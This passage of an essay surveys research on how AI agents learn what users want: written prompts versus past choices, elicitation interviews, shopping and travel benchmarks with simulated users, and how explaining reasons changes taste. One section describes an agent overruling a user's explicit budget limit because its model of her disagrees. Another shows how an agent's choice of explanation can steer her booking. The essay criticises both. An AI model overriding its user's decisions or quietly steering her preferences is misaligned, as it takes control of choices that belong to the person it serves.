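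Ellis and Huang then reran the analysis with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude, and the main results were similar. Prompts that GPT wrote did no better than people's own, at 71%, but GPT scored 74% with prompts that Claude had written. GPT was evidently able to use a good description but worse than Claude at writing one. The rerun used the same people's choices and prompts, so it tests whether the result depends on the model, but not whether other people would behave the same way.

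### Picking the better agent

The choice agent did better for 46% of people and the prompt agent for 28%, with the rest tied. The choice agent's advantage was largest among people who departed most from standard theory. For example, someone might prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair cuts both chances to a quarter, which in theory shouldn't change the preference. Among people who showed no such patterns, the two agents did about equally well. Each pattern lowered the prompt agent's match rate by 4.1 points and the choice agent's by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still show up in their choices.

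People were poor at picking the agent that would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56% chose the one with the higher match rate, which is not significantly better than chance.

This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it sounds. The two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per person, so which one counted as better often depended on one or two answers. Even someone who knew exactly how well they had written their prompt would often have picked the agent that scored worse. Some of the split between the 46% and the 28% must also be luck.

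People's beliefs about the agents are better evidence. Ellis and Huang paid participants 25 cents for each correct guess of how many questions an agent would get right. Those who had picked the prompt agent expected it to win, but on average it lost. Those who had picked the choice agent were right that it would win but greatly overestimated the margin.

### What lotteries leave out

A lottery consists entirely of numbers, so people can know what it is like without experiencing it, and everyone in the experiment saw every prize and probability. The new pairs also closely resembled the old ones, and two were earlier pairs with the prizes multiplied by ten. This similarity probably helped the choice agent. The woman's past choices are less similar to her new one, because her bills cover plenty of ordinary dinners but no seventieth birthday.

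So the result doesn't settle how an agent should learn about taste or loyalty, and the best method could be different for each. She may find it easier to choose a room she likes than to describe one, in which case the agent would learn her taste better from her choices. But if she writes "he's my oldest friend, and we had Mum's last birthday there", the agent learns something it couldn't have learned from the bills.

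The scoring also favours past choices over written instructions, because an agent is scored only on how many of the person's choices it predicts. Someone might write "always take the higher average payment" and break that rule ten minutes later. This lowers the prompt's score, even though the person might, on reflection, prefer the agent to follow the rule. Ellis and Huang acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that when people give in to short-term temptation, it may be unclear which preference is the true one.

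### The same goal in different words

A prompt may serve its writer badly because the writer doesn't know what they want or can't explain it. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) removed the first possibility by giving every participant the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and one to sell it, and these agents bargained with other participants' agents. If there was no deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned larger bonuses the more of this money their agents won. They could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts.

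Deals between agents varied at least as much as deals between people bargaining directly, even though the prompt writers shared a goal and used a standard agent. Imas and colleagues report that the writers' measured traits explained about 17% of the variation, while a numerical summary of their prompts explained 63%. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers and uses the study to promote them, says in its summary, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, that about 35% of deals between people split the money equally, compared with roughly 14% of deals between agents. If that is right, many prompt writers cared about fairness, or at least practised it face to face, but did not think to include it in their instructions.

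Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective *machine fluency*, and they expect it to become a source of inequality. The experiment can't fully separate this ability from bargaining skill. Someone who tells the seller's agent to open at $19,000 has explained a bad plan clearly. For the birthday booking, the woman's ability to convey what she cares about matters more, because she doesn't need a strategy.

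In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the wording of instructions seemed to matter much less. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, and agents then bought and sold their belongings without consulting them again. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether things sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. Those prices were also instructions, and much more specific than "negotiate hard", although these sellers' belongings may have been worth more.

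The choice of model made a clearer difference. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. They couldn't easily notice the difference, because a person who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't normally learn that another agent would have got $65.

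### Broad priorities and concrete requests

Many assistants invite users to describe what they want in general terms, such as accurate, creative or concise. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the PRISM data to check what can be learned from such descriptions. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated how important seven attributes of AI answers were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then held several conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100.

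Length was the feature most strongly associated with their scores, although the survey had not mentioned it. Among answers to the same message, one that was longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or reminders that the writer was an AI took off 2.1.

Chen and colleagues also built a simple text measure for each attribute in the survey, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who called an attribute important gave no detectably greater weight to its text measure. People may not know what they reward, or, equally possible, counting numbers and names may be a poor way to measure factuality. The second explanation has some support, because the results changed when Chen and colleagues measured an attribute by how other participants perceived the model that wrote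 the answer. People who cared relatively more about an attribute then gave higher scores to models that others considered strong on it.

So the stated priorities were informative, but too broad to show how long an answer should be. They were also importance ratings without ranges, the kind that did worst in the experiments on weights. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89. Nearly everyone wants both, and the ratings don't show how much of one a person would give up for the other.

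Specific complaints were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. An assistant seems to learn something from "Your last answer was too long" that it may not learn from "I value conciseness". In the birthday example, a remark like "the last place was so loud that Dad gave up talking" is more useful to an agent than a high rating for atmosphere.

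Personal information did not help much in predicting which answers a person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of pairs in the right order, and adding stated priorities produced no detectable improvement. Adding past requests about length and similar feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Learning individual weights from a person's own other ratings lowered it by 0.02 points, so past choices did no better than what people had said they wanted. A stronger model of the average person, which used no personal information, added 1.11 points.

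This differs from the lottery experiment, where two choices did as well as a prompt. People choosing between lotteries differ largely in how they feel about risk, and a well-chosen pair tests that directly. AI answers differ in dozens of ways at once, and the median participant in PRISM had only six conversations. People had stable individual tastes, particularly about length, but Chen and colleagues couldn't estimate them reliably from so little data. Restaurants, like AI answers, differ in many ways at once, so an agent shouldn't assume it understands the woman's tastes after watching her choose twice.

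### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A person who trusts neither her prompt nor her history can make the final decision herself. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people want to keep and whether keeping it benefits them. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an adviser that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's draft moves, and one with a delegate that moved for the player without asking. The same AI model powered all three, and players could always ignore it.

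When asked which they would want next time, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. But only the delegate seemed to help. Groups with access to it captured 8.4 percentage points more of the available gains than groups in an earlier study without AI, compared with 0.6 points more for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing all three.

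Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter", in which players often changed or ignored the AI's advice. In games with the adviser, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created more value than those players devised themselves. Players also had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took about ten seconds to respond, which made its advice harder to use.

The experimenters set the players' goals by assigning each person a value for every colour of chip. The AI therefore had little to learn about what a player wanted, and overriding it could improve the result only if the player was the better trader. If the woman overrides a recommendation to book the stranger's restaurant, she may be correcting the agent's understanding of what she wants. The experiment gives a reason to delegate when the goal is clear but hard to achieve, and much less reason to delegate the birthday dinner, where the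 agent's main difficulty is finding out the goal.

### When words and choices conflict

Some apparent conflicts are really gaps in the instruction. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. If the traveller has always paid extra to avoid long layovers, the agent can infer from that history that "cheapest" probably meant the cheapest of the flights the traveller would consider.

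Written instructions and past choices conflict if the woman writes "keep the bill under $1,300 this time" after years of dinners at her friend's restaurant, where this one would cost $1,800. One reason to follow her note is that she can use it to express a wish to change, which her past choices can't show. Those choices may also reflect mistakes or constraints. Perhaps she went to her friend's because nowhere else nearby was open on Mondays, or because he was standing in the doorway and it would have been awkward to walk past. Even an accurate record of someone's taste can mislead an agent about what they need now. In Project Deal, an agent bought one participant a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

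The case for following her past choices is that she made them with real options in front of her and paid for them. People often write instructions before they have seen what is available, and they often leave out things that matter to them. They may also want to sound thriftier or more generous than they are. She might want to be thrifty in general and still feel terrible about this particular evening.

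The lottery experiment only slightly supports using choices as a tiebreaker. When the choice agent and the prompt agent disagreed, one of them had to be right, and the three-point gap implies that the choice agent was right about 14 times out of 25. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the prompt, Claude followed the prompt's prediction in 67% of conflicts and GPT did in 49%. They suggest that differences in training explain this, but they didn't test it. A user who switches models may therefore unknowingly change how much her instructions count.

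An agent could treat the note as one more piece of evidence. Suppose it again assumes that the woman is either loyal or thrifty, and that the probability she is loyal has risen to 0.91 after two past choices. If a thrifty woman is three times as likely to write such a note, the probability falls to about 0.78. That is still far above one-third, the point at which the stranger's restaurant becomes the better booking, so the agent would book the $1,800 dinner even though it exceeds her written limit.

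The arithmetic is correct, but the agent is wrong to treat the note only as evidence of what she wants. The note is also a decision about her own money, which she is entitled to make even if she later regrets it. An agent that overrules her whenever its model disagrees is, in an important sense, no longer acting on her behalf. It would also make change very hard for her, because every attempt would have to outweigh years of old habits. If the agent then added its own booking to her history, the next attempt would be harder still.

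An explicit instruction that clearly covers the case should normally take priority over past choices, which should fill the gaps. The instruction deserves the most weight when it shows she has the old pattern in mind, as in "I know we always go to his place, but not this year". It deserves less when it is old or general, such as a spending limit she typed into a settings page before her father's birthday came up. Her history is then a good reason to check with her, especially if a booking would be hard to undo. The agent could hold the stranger's table and tell her that her limit rules out her friend's restaurant, where the family held her mother's last birthday. She can then keep the limit or raise it.

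## Interviews conducted by a language model

If the woman's note leaves gaps, the agent can interview her. A language model asks questions, choosing each one based on the conversation so far. Afterwards it receives the transcript and an option she hasn't judged, and predicts whether she would choose it. Nobody has to list the attributes beforehand or turn her answers into weights.

Unlike a fixed questionnaire, a language model can ask follow-up questions. If a user planning a group dinner asks for "somewhere warm", the model can ask which restaurant last felt warm to her and why. If she mentions that a friend owns one of the restaurants, it can ask whether he is expecting the group. She might not have thought to write down either answer.

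### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). They want a procedure that keeps the following total as small as possible, on average across users:

α × C + β × A.

Here C is the effort required of the person, such as the number of words she types, and A is the mismatch between the model's predictions and her own judgments. The designer sets their weights, α and β. Without the first term, the best procedure might be an interview that lasted for hours. Li and colleagues gave everyone up to five minutes and compared how well each method predicted people's judgments, rather than trying to minimise the weighted total directly.

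GPT-4 wrote the questions. In some interviews it made up examples for people to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking. In others it asked only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoyed reading about health. In the rest it asked open questions, such as what hobbies the person had and why they enjoyed them. Li and colleagues had also tried letting people chat freely with GPT-4, but the model repeated itself or lost track of the task.

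Each of the 388 participants used one method on one subject. Some said which of 16 online articles they would like to read, and others judged whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in each of 28 situations. A third group decided which of 54 strings of text looked like valid email addresses. The email task tests whether an interview can draw out rules that people apply but can't state, though it is only loosely about taste.

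For comparison, other participants wrote a prompt. On the news task, some rated real articles instead. The researchers picked these articles either at random or by active learning, which here meant rotating through 15 clusters of similar articles.

Open questions did significantly better than every alternative on the news and email address tasks, but only matched written prompts on the task about stealing bread. The score measured how much probability the model gave to the person's actual answers and rewarded methods that improved early, so it is hard to convert the gain into a number of extra articles predicted correctly. When Li and colleagues looked only at the end of the five minutes, the interviews generally still led, but not always significantly, so part of their advantage was speed.

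People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. Prompt writers overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they had covered their news preferences at 5.3 on average before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

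The results depend partly on the model. When GPT-4o made predictions from the same transcripts, open questions still gave the best predictions for news but fell behind for email addresses, apparently because careless answers misled it more easily. Mixtral, a smaller open model, predicted about as well as GPT-4 but was worse at adapting its questions to participants' answers. After one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

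### Questions that people can't answer yet

Even a good interviewer learns little from a question the person can't answer. If preferences often form during the conversation, the woman may say only "something nice" when asked what atmosphere she wants. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that most AI agents wrongly treat their users as experts who already know what they want and only need to be asked.

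Their alternative, CoPref, is a model of a user who learns during the conversation. At each turn *t*, the user has formed preferences about a set of features, *S_t*, which starts small. The agent can add a feature to the set, but only by mentioning it in a way that suits the feature:

| Type of feature | When she can form a preference | What the agent must do | Birthday dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
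| Search | As soon as someone asks | Ask, show an example or explain | Price |
| Experience | After seeing real options | Show examples | The feel of the room |
| Credence | After learning what the feature means | Explain | A hearing loop |

A hearing loop sends sound straight to a hearing aid, which could matter a great deal to her father, but she can't ask for one if she has never heard of it. The labels come from economics, where a credence feature is usually one that buyers can't check even after buying, such as whether the fish was caught by line. CoPref uses "credence" more loosely, for anything that needs explaining first. The categories depend on the person, since a restaurant critic could probably describe the right room without seeing any photographs.

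Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and an explanation. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

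The researchers call these preferences "unlocked", meaning only that the person typed something into the box. They didn't check whether the preference lasted or affected a purchase. The study also had no comparison group that asked for help, received none and had to answer anyway, so some people might have typed a preference without help. The study does show that people often want something other than another question, though offering them a button for examples probably encouraged them to use it.

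### Finding the item and recognising it

To test agents on users like these, Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a set of simulated shopping tasks covering clothes, films and books. Each catalogue has 100 simulated users, each with a target item that a real person once bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and writes a report recommending five items. The user then picks one, using only the preferences formed during the conversation.

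The main measure, *team accuracy*, is how often the user picks the target. An agent can therefore find the right item and still fail because the user doesn't recognise it. In the birthday dinner example, the agent might list the right restaurant third and describe it so badly that the woman books the first.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. No model that had to learn preferences in conversation exceeded 56% on any catalogue.

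| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Having to talk to users accounts for only part of the drop. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when users could answer any question about any feature, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the best average. It typically used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly.

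Saracay and colleagues found two reasons users missed a target that was in the report. Some reports left out or misdescribed features that would have identified it. More often, the user had never formed the preferences needed to tell it from the other four items. The researchers separated these causes by repeating the final choice, first with complete descriptions of the items and then with a user who also had every preference. Missing preferences explained most of the misses for every model except gpt-oss-120b. Missing preferences also left the agents with too little to search for, so the target was often absent from the report.

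All the agents asked questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features unprompted, even though their instructions summarised the theory. Their descriptions of examples also tended to repeat what the user had already asked for. When the researchers replaced these with descriptions listing every catalogue feature, GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. However, a real user would probably stop reading such long descriptions, whereas a simulated user can take in dozens of features at once.

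Past purchases didn't make up for the weak conversations. Giving GPT-4.1 mini the user's history lowered its average accuracy to 24%.

Developers can also train a model to help people work out what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *DiscoverLLM* with simulated users whose wishes became more specific in steps, such as from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". The model earned a point for each wish it helped the user discover, and lost up to a point for a long reply. A model that mostly asked clarifying questions did poorly, because the simulated users couldn't answer them. Offering several different drafts worked better.

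Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with instructions to help users explore. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% amounts to one person. Participants praised the trained model for anticipating what they wanted, though some found its options overwhelming.

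### Preferences that come out midway

A person may also know what she wants and not mention it, or change her mind when she learns what is available. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on four kinds of preference, using simulated users who are shopping or booking travel. The user withholds some preferences until the agent asks. Some are flexible, so the user is partly satisfied even if they aren't met. Some are impossible to meet, and the agent must find out what the user would accept instead. Others appear only when the agent mentions something relevant, as when the woman hears that one restaurant has a private room and realises she wants one.

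Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but it met every preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. Its average scores with standard instructions, from 0 to 1, varied widely by type:

| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to meet | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Discovered midway | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The high score for flexible preferences is partly due to the scoring, which gives some credit even when the agent misses them. The very low score for discovered preferences in shopping may also exaggerate the problem. In one task, a user looking for protein powder wants a 19-serving tub but reveals this only if the agent mentions that size. Few real shoppers would discover such a specific preference that way.

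Telling agents to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. Claude's results barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked so many more questions that it finished only 57% of the travel tasks, down from 100%.

People also hint at preferences instead of stating them. In Qian, Liu and colleagues' *UserBench* (2025), a simulated traveller who wants a direct flight might say only that they keep a tight schedule. The agent has to ask about the right subject and work out what the hint means. When agents could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, the best agent uncovered 26% of the preferences through its own questions. Longer conversations didn't reliably improve the results.

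Learning preferences and using them were separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences but scored slightly below GPT-4o on its recommendations. When agents could recommend several options and were scored only on the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, while the share of preferences it uncovered by asking fell from 24% to 13%. An agent that sends the woman a long list of restaurants may likewise include the right one without having learned much about her.

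### How far to trust simulated users

Apart from the GATE interviews and the two small studies with people, all of this evidence comes from language models simulating users. Researchers can easily repeat a simulated conversation hundreds of times, but the simulated users may not behave like people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most simulators were too cooperative. They gave more information at once than people did and complained less when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

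Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. In GATE, Li and colleagues found that results with simulated users predicted which methods would work best with people on news and email addresses, but not on moral judgments.

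None of this shows that the CoShop scores are too high, because CoShop's users may be harder to help than people. They follow strict rules about what they can learn and say. A CoShop user can't bring up a preference that the agent hasn't unlocked, whereas the woman might mention her father's hearing while answering a question about parking.

The rules also produce some strange users. CoShop uses past purchases to decide which features need explaining, and treats values that are rare in the catalogue as credence features. As a result, all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author, although real readers often start with the author. In a check, the software that reads the agents' messages interpreted only 74% of questions correctly.

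Another problem is that CoShop scores agents against a single target item. It treats every relevant feature of that item as something the user wants, which comes to about 88 preferences for a film. Few people have that many, so an agent that uncovers a quarter of them may have learned everything the person cares about. CoShop also counts it as a failure if the user picks a different black sweater from the one in the purchase record, although the buyer might have liked it just as much. Automatic scoring made the same kind of error in the customer service tasks, where people judged that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded.

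CoPref also assumes that a preference never changes once the user has formed it. Kim and colleagues make the same assumption, and they found a genuine reversal in only 4 of their 75 conversations with people. That is mildly reassuring for a writing task that took about 15 minutes, but it is little evidence that the woman's preferences will stay fixed while she plans a dinner over several weeks, with her brother offering opinions.

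The newest models in these benchmarks are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores probably no longer reflect what agents can do. The more lasting result is the comparison within CoShop, where the same models did much worse when users needed more from them than questions.

### When an explanation also steers

In CoPref, each preference comes from the target item, so its correct value is fixed before the conversation starts. The agent's explanations can reveal that value but not change it. The simulated user ends up wanting the same sweater whether the agent describes wool as warm or as itchy. A real person who knew nothing about wool might want a different sweater depending on which description they heard.

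Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model, where the assistant can bring out only wishes the user was already disposed to have. They point out that someone who starts with no direction may build their wishes entirely from the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence, though they didn't test how much more.

Suppose the agent tells the woman about hearing loops and adds that the stranger's restaurant has one. This is true and useful, and she may decide to hold the party there. The agent could instead have explained that a small, carpeted room is easier for someone who is hard of hearing than a large room with bare walls, which might favour her friend's restaurant. She would probably stand by either reason afterwards, so checking whether she endorses it won't reveal that the agent's choice of explanation decided the booking. She would also struggle to notice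 what the agent left out, because she didn't know the subject.

Li and colleagues looked for signs that their interviews had changed people's judgments. For each test item, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a prompt, and found no consistent difference. But changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Their interviewer also asked questions rather than explaining anything, and had no stake in the answers.

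A direct test would be to give people one of two accurate explanations at random, record their preferences, and then give them the other explanation. If the two groups still disagreed after hearing both, the order would be influencing their preferences. An agent can reduce the risk by giving the woman both explanations before asking what she prefers, and by telling her which restaurant each one favours.

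## Taste and the limits of giving reasons

If the woman says she prefers one restaurant's dining room to another's, an interviewer will naturally ask why. The question works well for many preferences, but the answer can mislead an agent about taste. People often recognise what they like more reliably than they can describe it, like the interviewee who wanted a hotel room with the right "feel". The woman might not know whether the light, the ceiling or the noise makes a dining room suit her, but she will probably give a reason anyway if the agent presses her.

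### Reasons for liking jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether looking for reasons changes people's judgments. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, which experts for *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Half of the students then listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, while the others listed their reasons for choosing their university subject. The experimenter told students that the jam lists were only for organising their thoughts, then threw them in the bin (Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*). A second experimenter, who didn't know which list each student had written, then collected their ratings of the jams from 1 to 9.

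Among students who had written about their university subject, ratings of the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Among those who had given reasons for their views on the jams, the correlation was only 0.11.

In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, which is close to what people do in decision analysis. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Rating all the attributes seemed to make the courses look more alike.

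But people can know their own taste without agreeing with experts, and someone who enjoys the 44th-ranked jam makes no mistake by buying it. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises further doubts. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have muddled the flavours. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though that sample is too small to be conclusive. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent with their reasons.

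### Posters that people took home

A later experiment judged choices by people's own satisfaction instead of by expert opinion. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Some of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. They all rated the posters and were then surprised with the offer to take one home. The experimenter left the room while they chose.

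Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). A different experimenter later reached 40 of the 43 by phone, after an average of 25 days for most of the group. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation on the average question.

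The lists of reasons may explain this result. The women wrote about twice as many good points as bad points for the humorous posters, but roughly equal numbers for the paintings. It is easier to explain why a cat is funny than to explain the appeal of a Monet. Their ratings then followed their reasons closely, with a correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded over the following weeks and the women went back to seeing posters in their usual way.

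If that is right, the women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster should have been the least satisfied, and they were. But among the women who took a painting, those who gave reasons were also less satisfied, and switching to a humorous poster can't explain that. These subgroups are tiny, and Wilson and colleagues say their explanation needs a more direct test. The effect also seemed weaker among women who had taken more art courses, perhaps because they could better describe what they liked.

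Some psychologists went further and claimed that people choose better when something distracts them from thinking about the choice. In an early experiment, 60% of people picked the best of four cars after solving anagrams for a few minutes, compared with 25% after careful thought. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* reports several failed attempts to reproduce this kind of result. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people, in which about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they decided.

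Those failures concern distraction, so they don't refute the jam and poster results, but they are a reason not to conclude from those results that thinking generally makes decisions worse. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people's judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one.

### When an agent asks why

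Suppose the agent shows the woman photographs of two dining rooms, and she prefers the first. When the agent asks why, she says the second has ugly chairs. The agent now avoids ugly chairs, although she might not have minded them in better light. Giving that reason may also make her care about chairs, at least until the party is over.

An immediate test might not catch this. When a language model interviewed people about why they enjoyed their hobbies, the interviews predicted their taste in articles well, but the test came straight afterwards. In the poster study, too, people's reasons matched their ratings on the day, and the dissatisfaction appeared weeks later.

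The agent can reduce the risk by recording her reaction before it asks for an explanation. It can then treat the explanation as a guess and test it, for example by showing her a well-lit room with ugly chairs. It could also ask how she would feel walking into the room. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people can focus on a feeling without changing it, as long as they don't try to explain it.

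Asking why remains useful when the likely reasons are few and easy to name. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people probably like for the reasons they say they do. If the woman says she rejected a restaurant because her father couldn't hear anyone there, the agent should believe her.

### Learning taste without reasons

Recommender systems, which suggest films, music and products, mostly learn taste without asking for reasons. Many use *collaborative filtering*, which compares ratings or behaviour across a large number of people. If a diner loves six restaurants, and other people who love those six also love a seventh, the diner will probably like it too.

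In a common version, the system gives each person and each item a position in a shared space. To predict a rating, it multiplies the person's first coordinate by the item's first coordinate, does the same for the others, and adds the results. This sum is called the *dot product*. With two coordinates,

predicted rating = average + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂,

where (p₁, p₂) is the person's position and (q₁, q₂) is the item's. Training adjusts all the positions until the predictions come close to the ratings that people have already given.

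Suppose the average is 3 stars, and other diners' ratings place a bistro at (1, 1) and a steakhouse at (1, −1). The woman gives the bistro 5 stars, which is 2 above average, so her coordinates must add up to 2. She gives the steakhouse 2 stars, which is 1 below average, so her first coordinate minus her second must equal −1. That puts her at (0.5, 1.5). Her brother, who prefers the steakhouse, is at (1.5, −0.5).

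| Restaurant | Position | Her rating | Her brother's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro | (1, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Steakhouse | (1, −1) | 2 | 5 |
| Stranger's | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.3 (predicted) | 3.9 (predicted) |
| Friend's | (−1, 0.4) | 3.1 (predicted) | 1.3 (predicted) |

Nobody has to decide what the coordinates mean. The second coordinate might roughly track how quiet a restaurant is, or it might not match anything that people have a name for. Rotating every position by the same angle would leave all the predictions unchanged, so predictive accuracy doesn't favour directions that people would recognise.

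The method needs other people's ratings, so it can't place a restaurant that opened yesterday. Like other models built on pooled data, it also doesn't account for the friendship.

### When the same person gives a different rating

Because the woman has given only two ratings, her position depends heavily on each. If she had visited the steakhouse on a better night and given it 3 stars, her position would be (1, 1), and her predicted rating for her friend's restaurant would fall from 3.1 to 2.4. Real systems use more ratings and make more cautious predictions for people who have given only a few, but those ratings also vary with circumstances.

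Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a scale from 1 to 7, and again a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average for paintings and 0.80 for faces.

People's rankings also change. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank sets of eight pictures by preference, twice, two weeks apart. Undergraduates were the most consistent group, but even for them the average picture moved by about one place. For children aged 3 to 6 it moved by about two places, compared with about 2.6 for random orderings.

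This variation limits how accurate any recommender can appear. Researchers call the limit the *magic barrier*, which *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines as the lowest error to expect from any recommendation algorithm. The ratings of paintings give a rough idea of its size. Among the women who rated by their own taste, ratings still varied after accounting for stable differences between people and between paintings, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. A system that knew each woman's lasting taste perfectly would therefore still miss a typical rating by about that much.

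A developer who reports an error below the barrier has probably fitted noise. Even above the barrier, small differences in error between systems may mean little. According to *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), the ranking of very good recommenders can change when the same users rate the same items again, and the barrier's position is uncertain.

Averaging repeated answers would remove some of this variation, but some of it may reflect real changes in what the person wants. Someone can want a bright, busy painting one week and a quiet one the next.

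### How much taste people share

Other people's ratings are most useful when tastes are similar. Leder and colleagues had participants rate everything twice, so they could separate random variation from stable differences in taste. They divided the stable part into *shared taste*, the extent to which people prefer the same pictures, and *private taste*, the extent to which preferences differ from person to person. Private taste made up about 75% of the total for abstract paintings and 40% for faces.

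*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024), a much larger analysis of Australian twins, found a similar pattern. It attributed 69% of the variation in ratings of abstract images to differences between individuals, compared with 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they are shares of all the variation, including noise, and exclude people whose repeated ratings were very inconsistent. Still, both studies suggest that other people's ratings predict someone's taste in faces better than their taste in abstract images.

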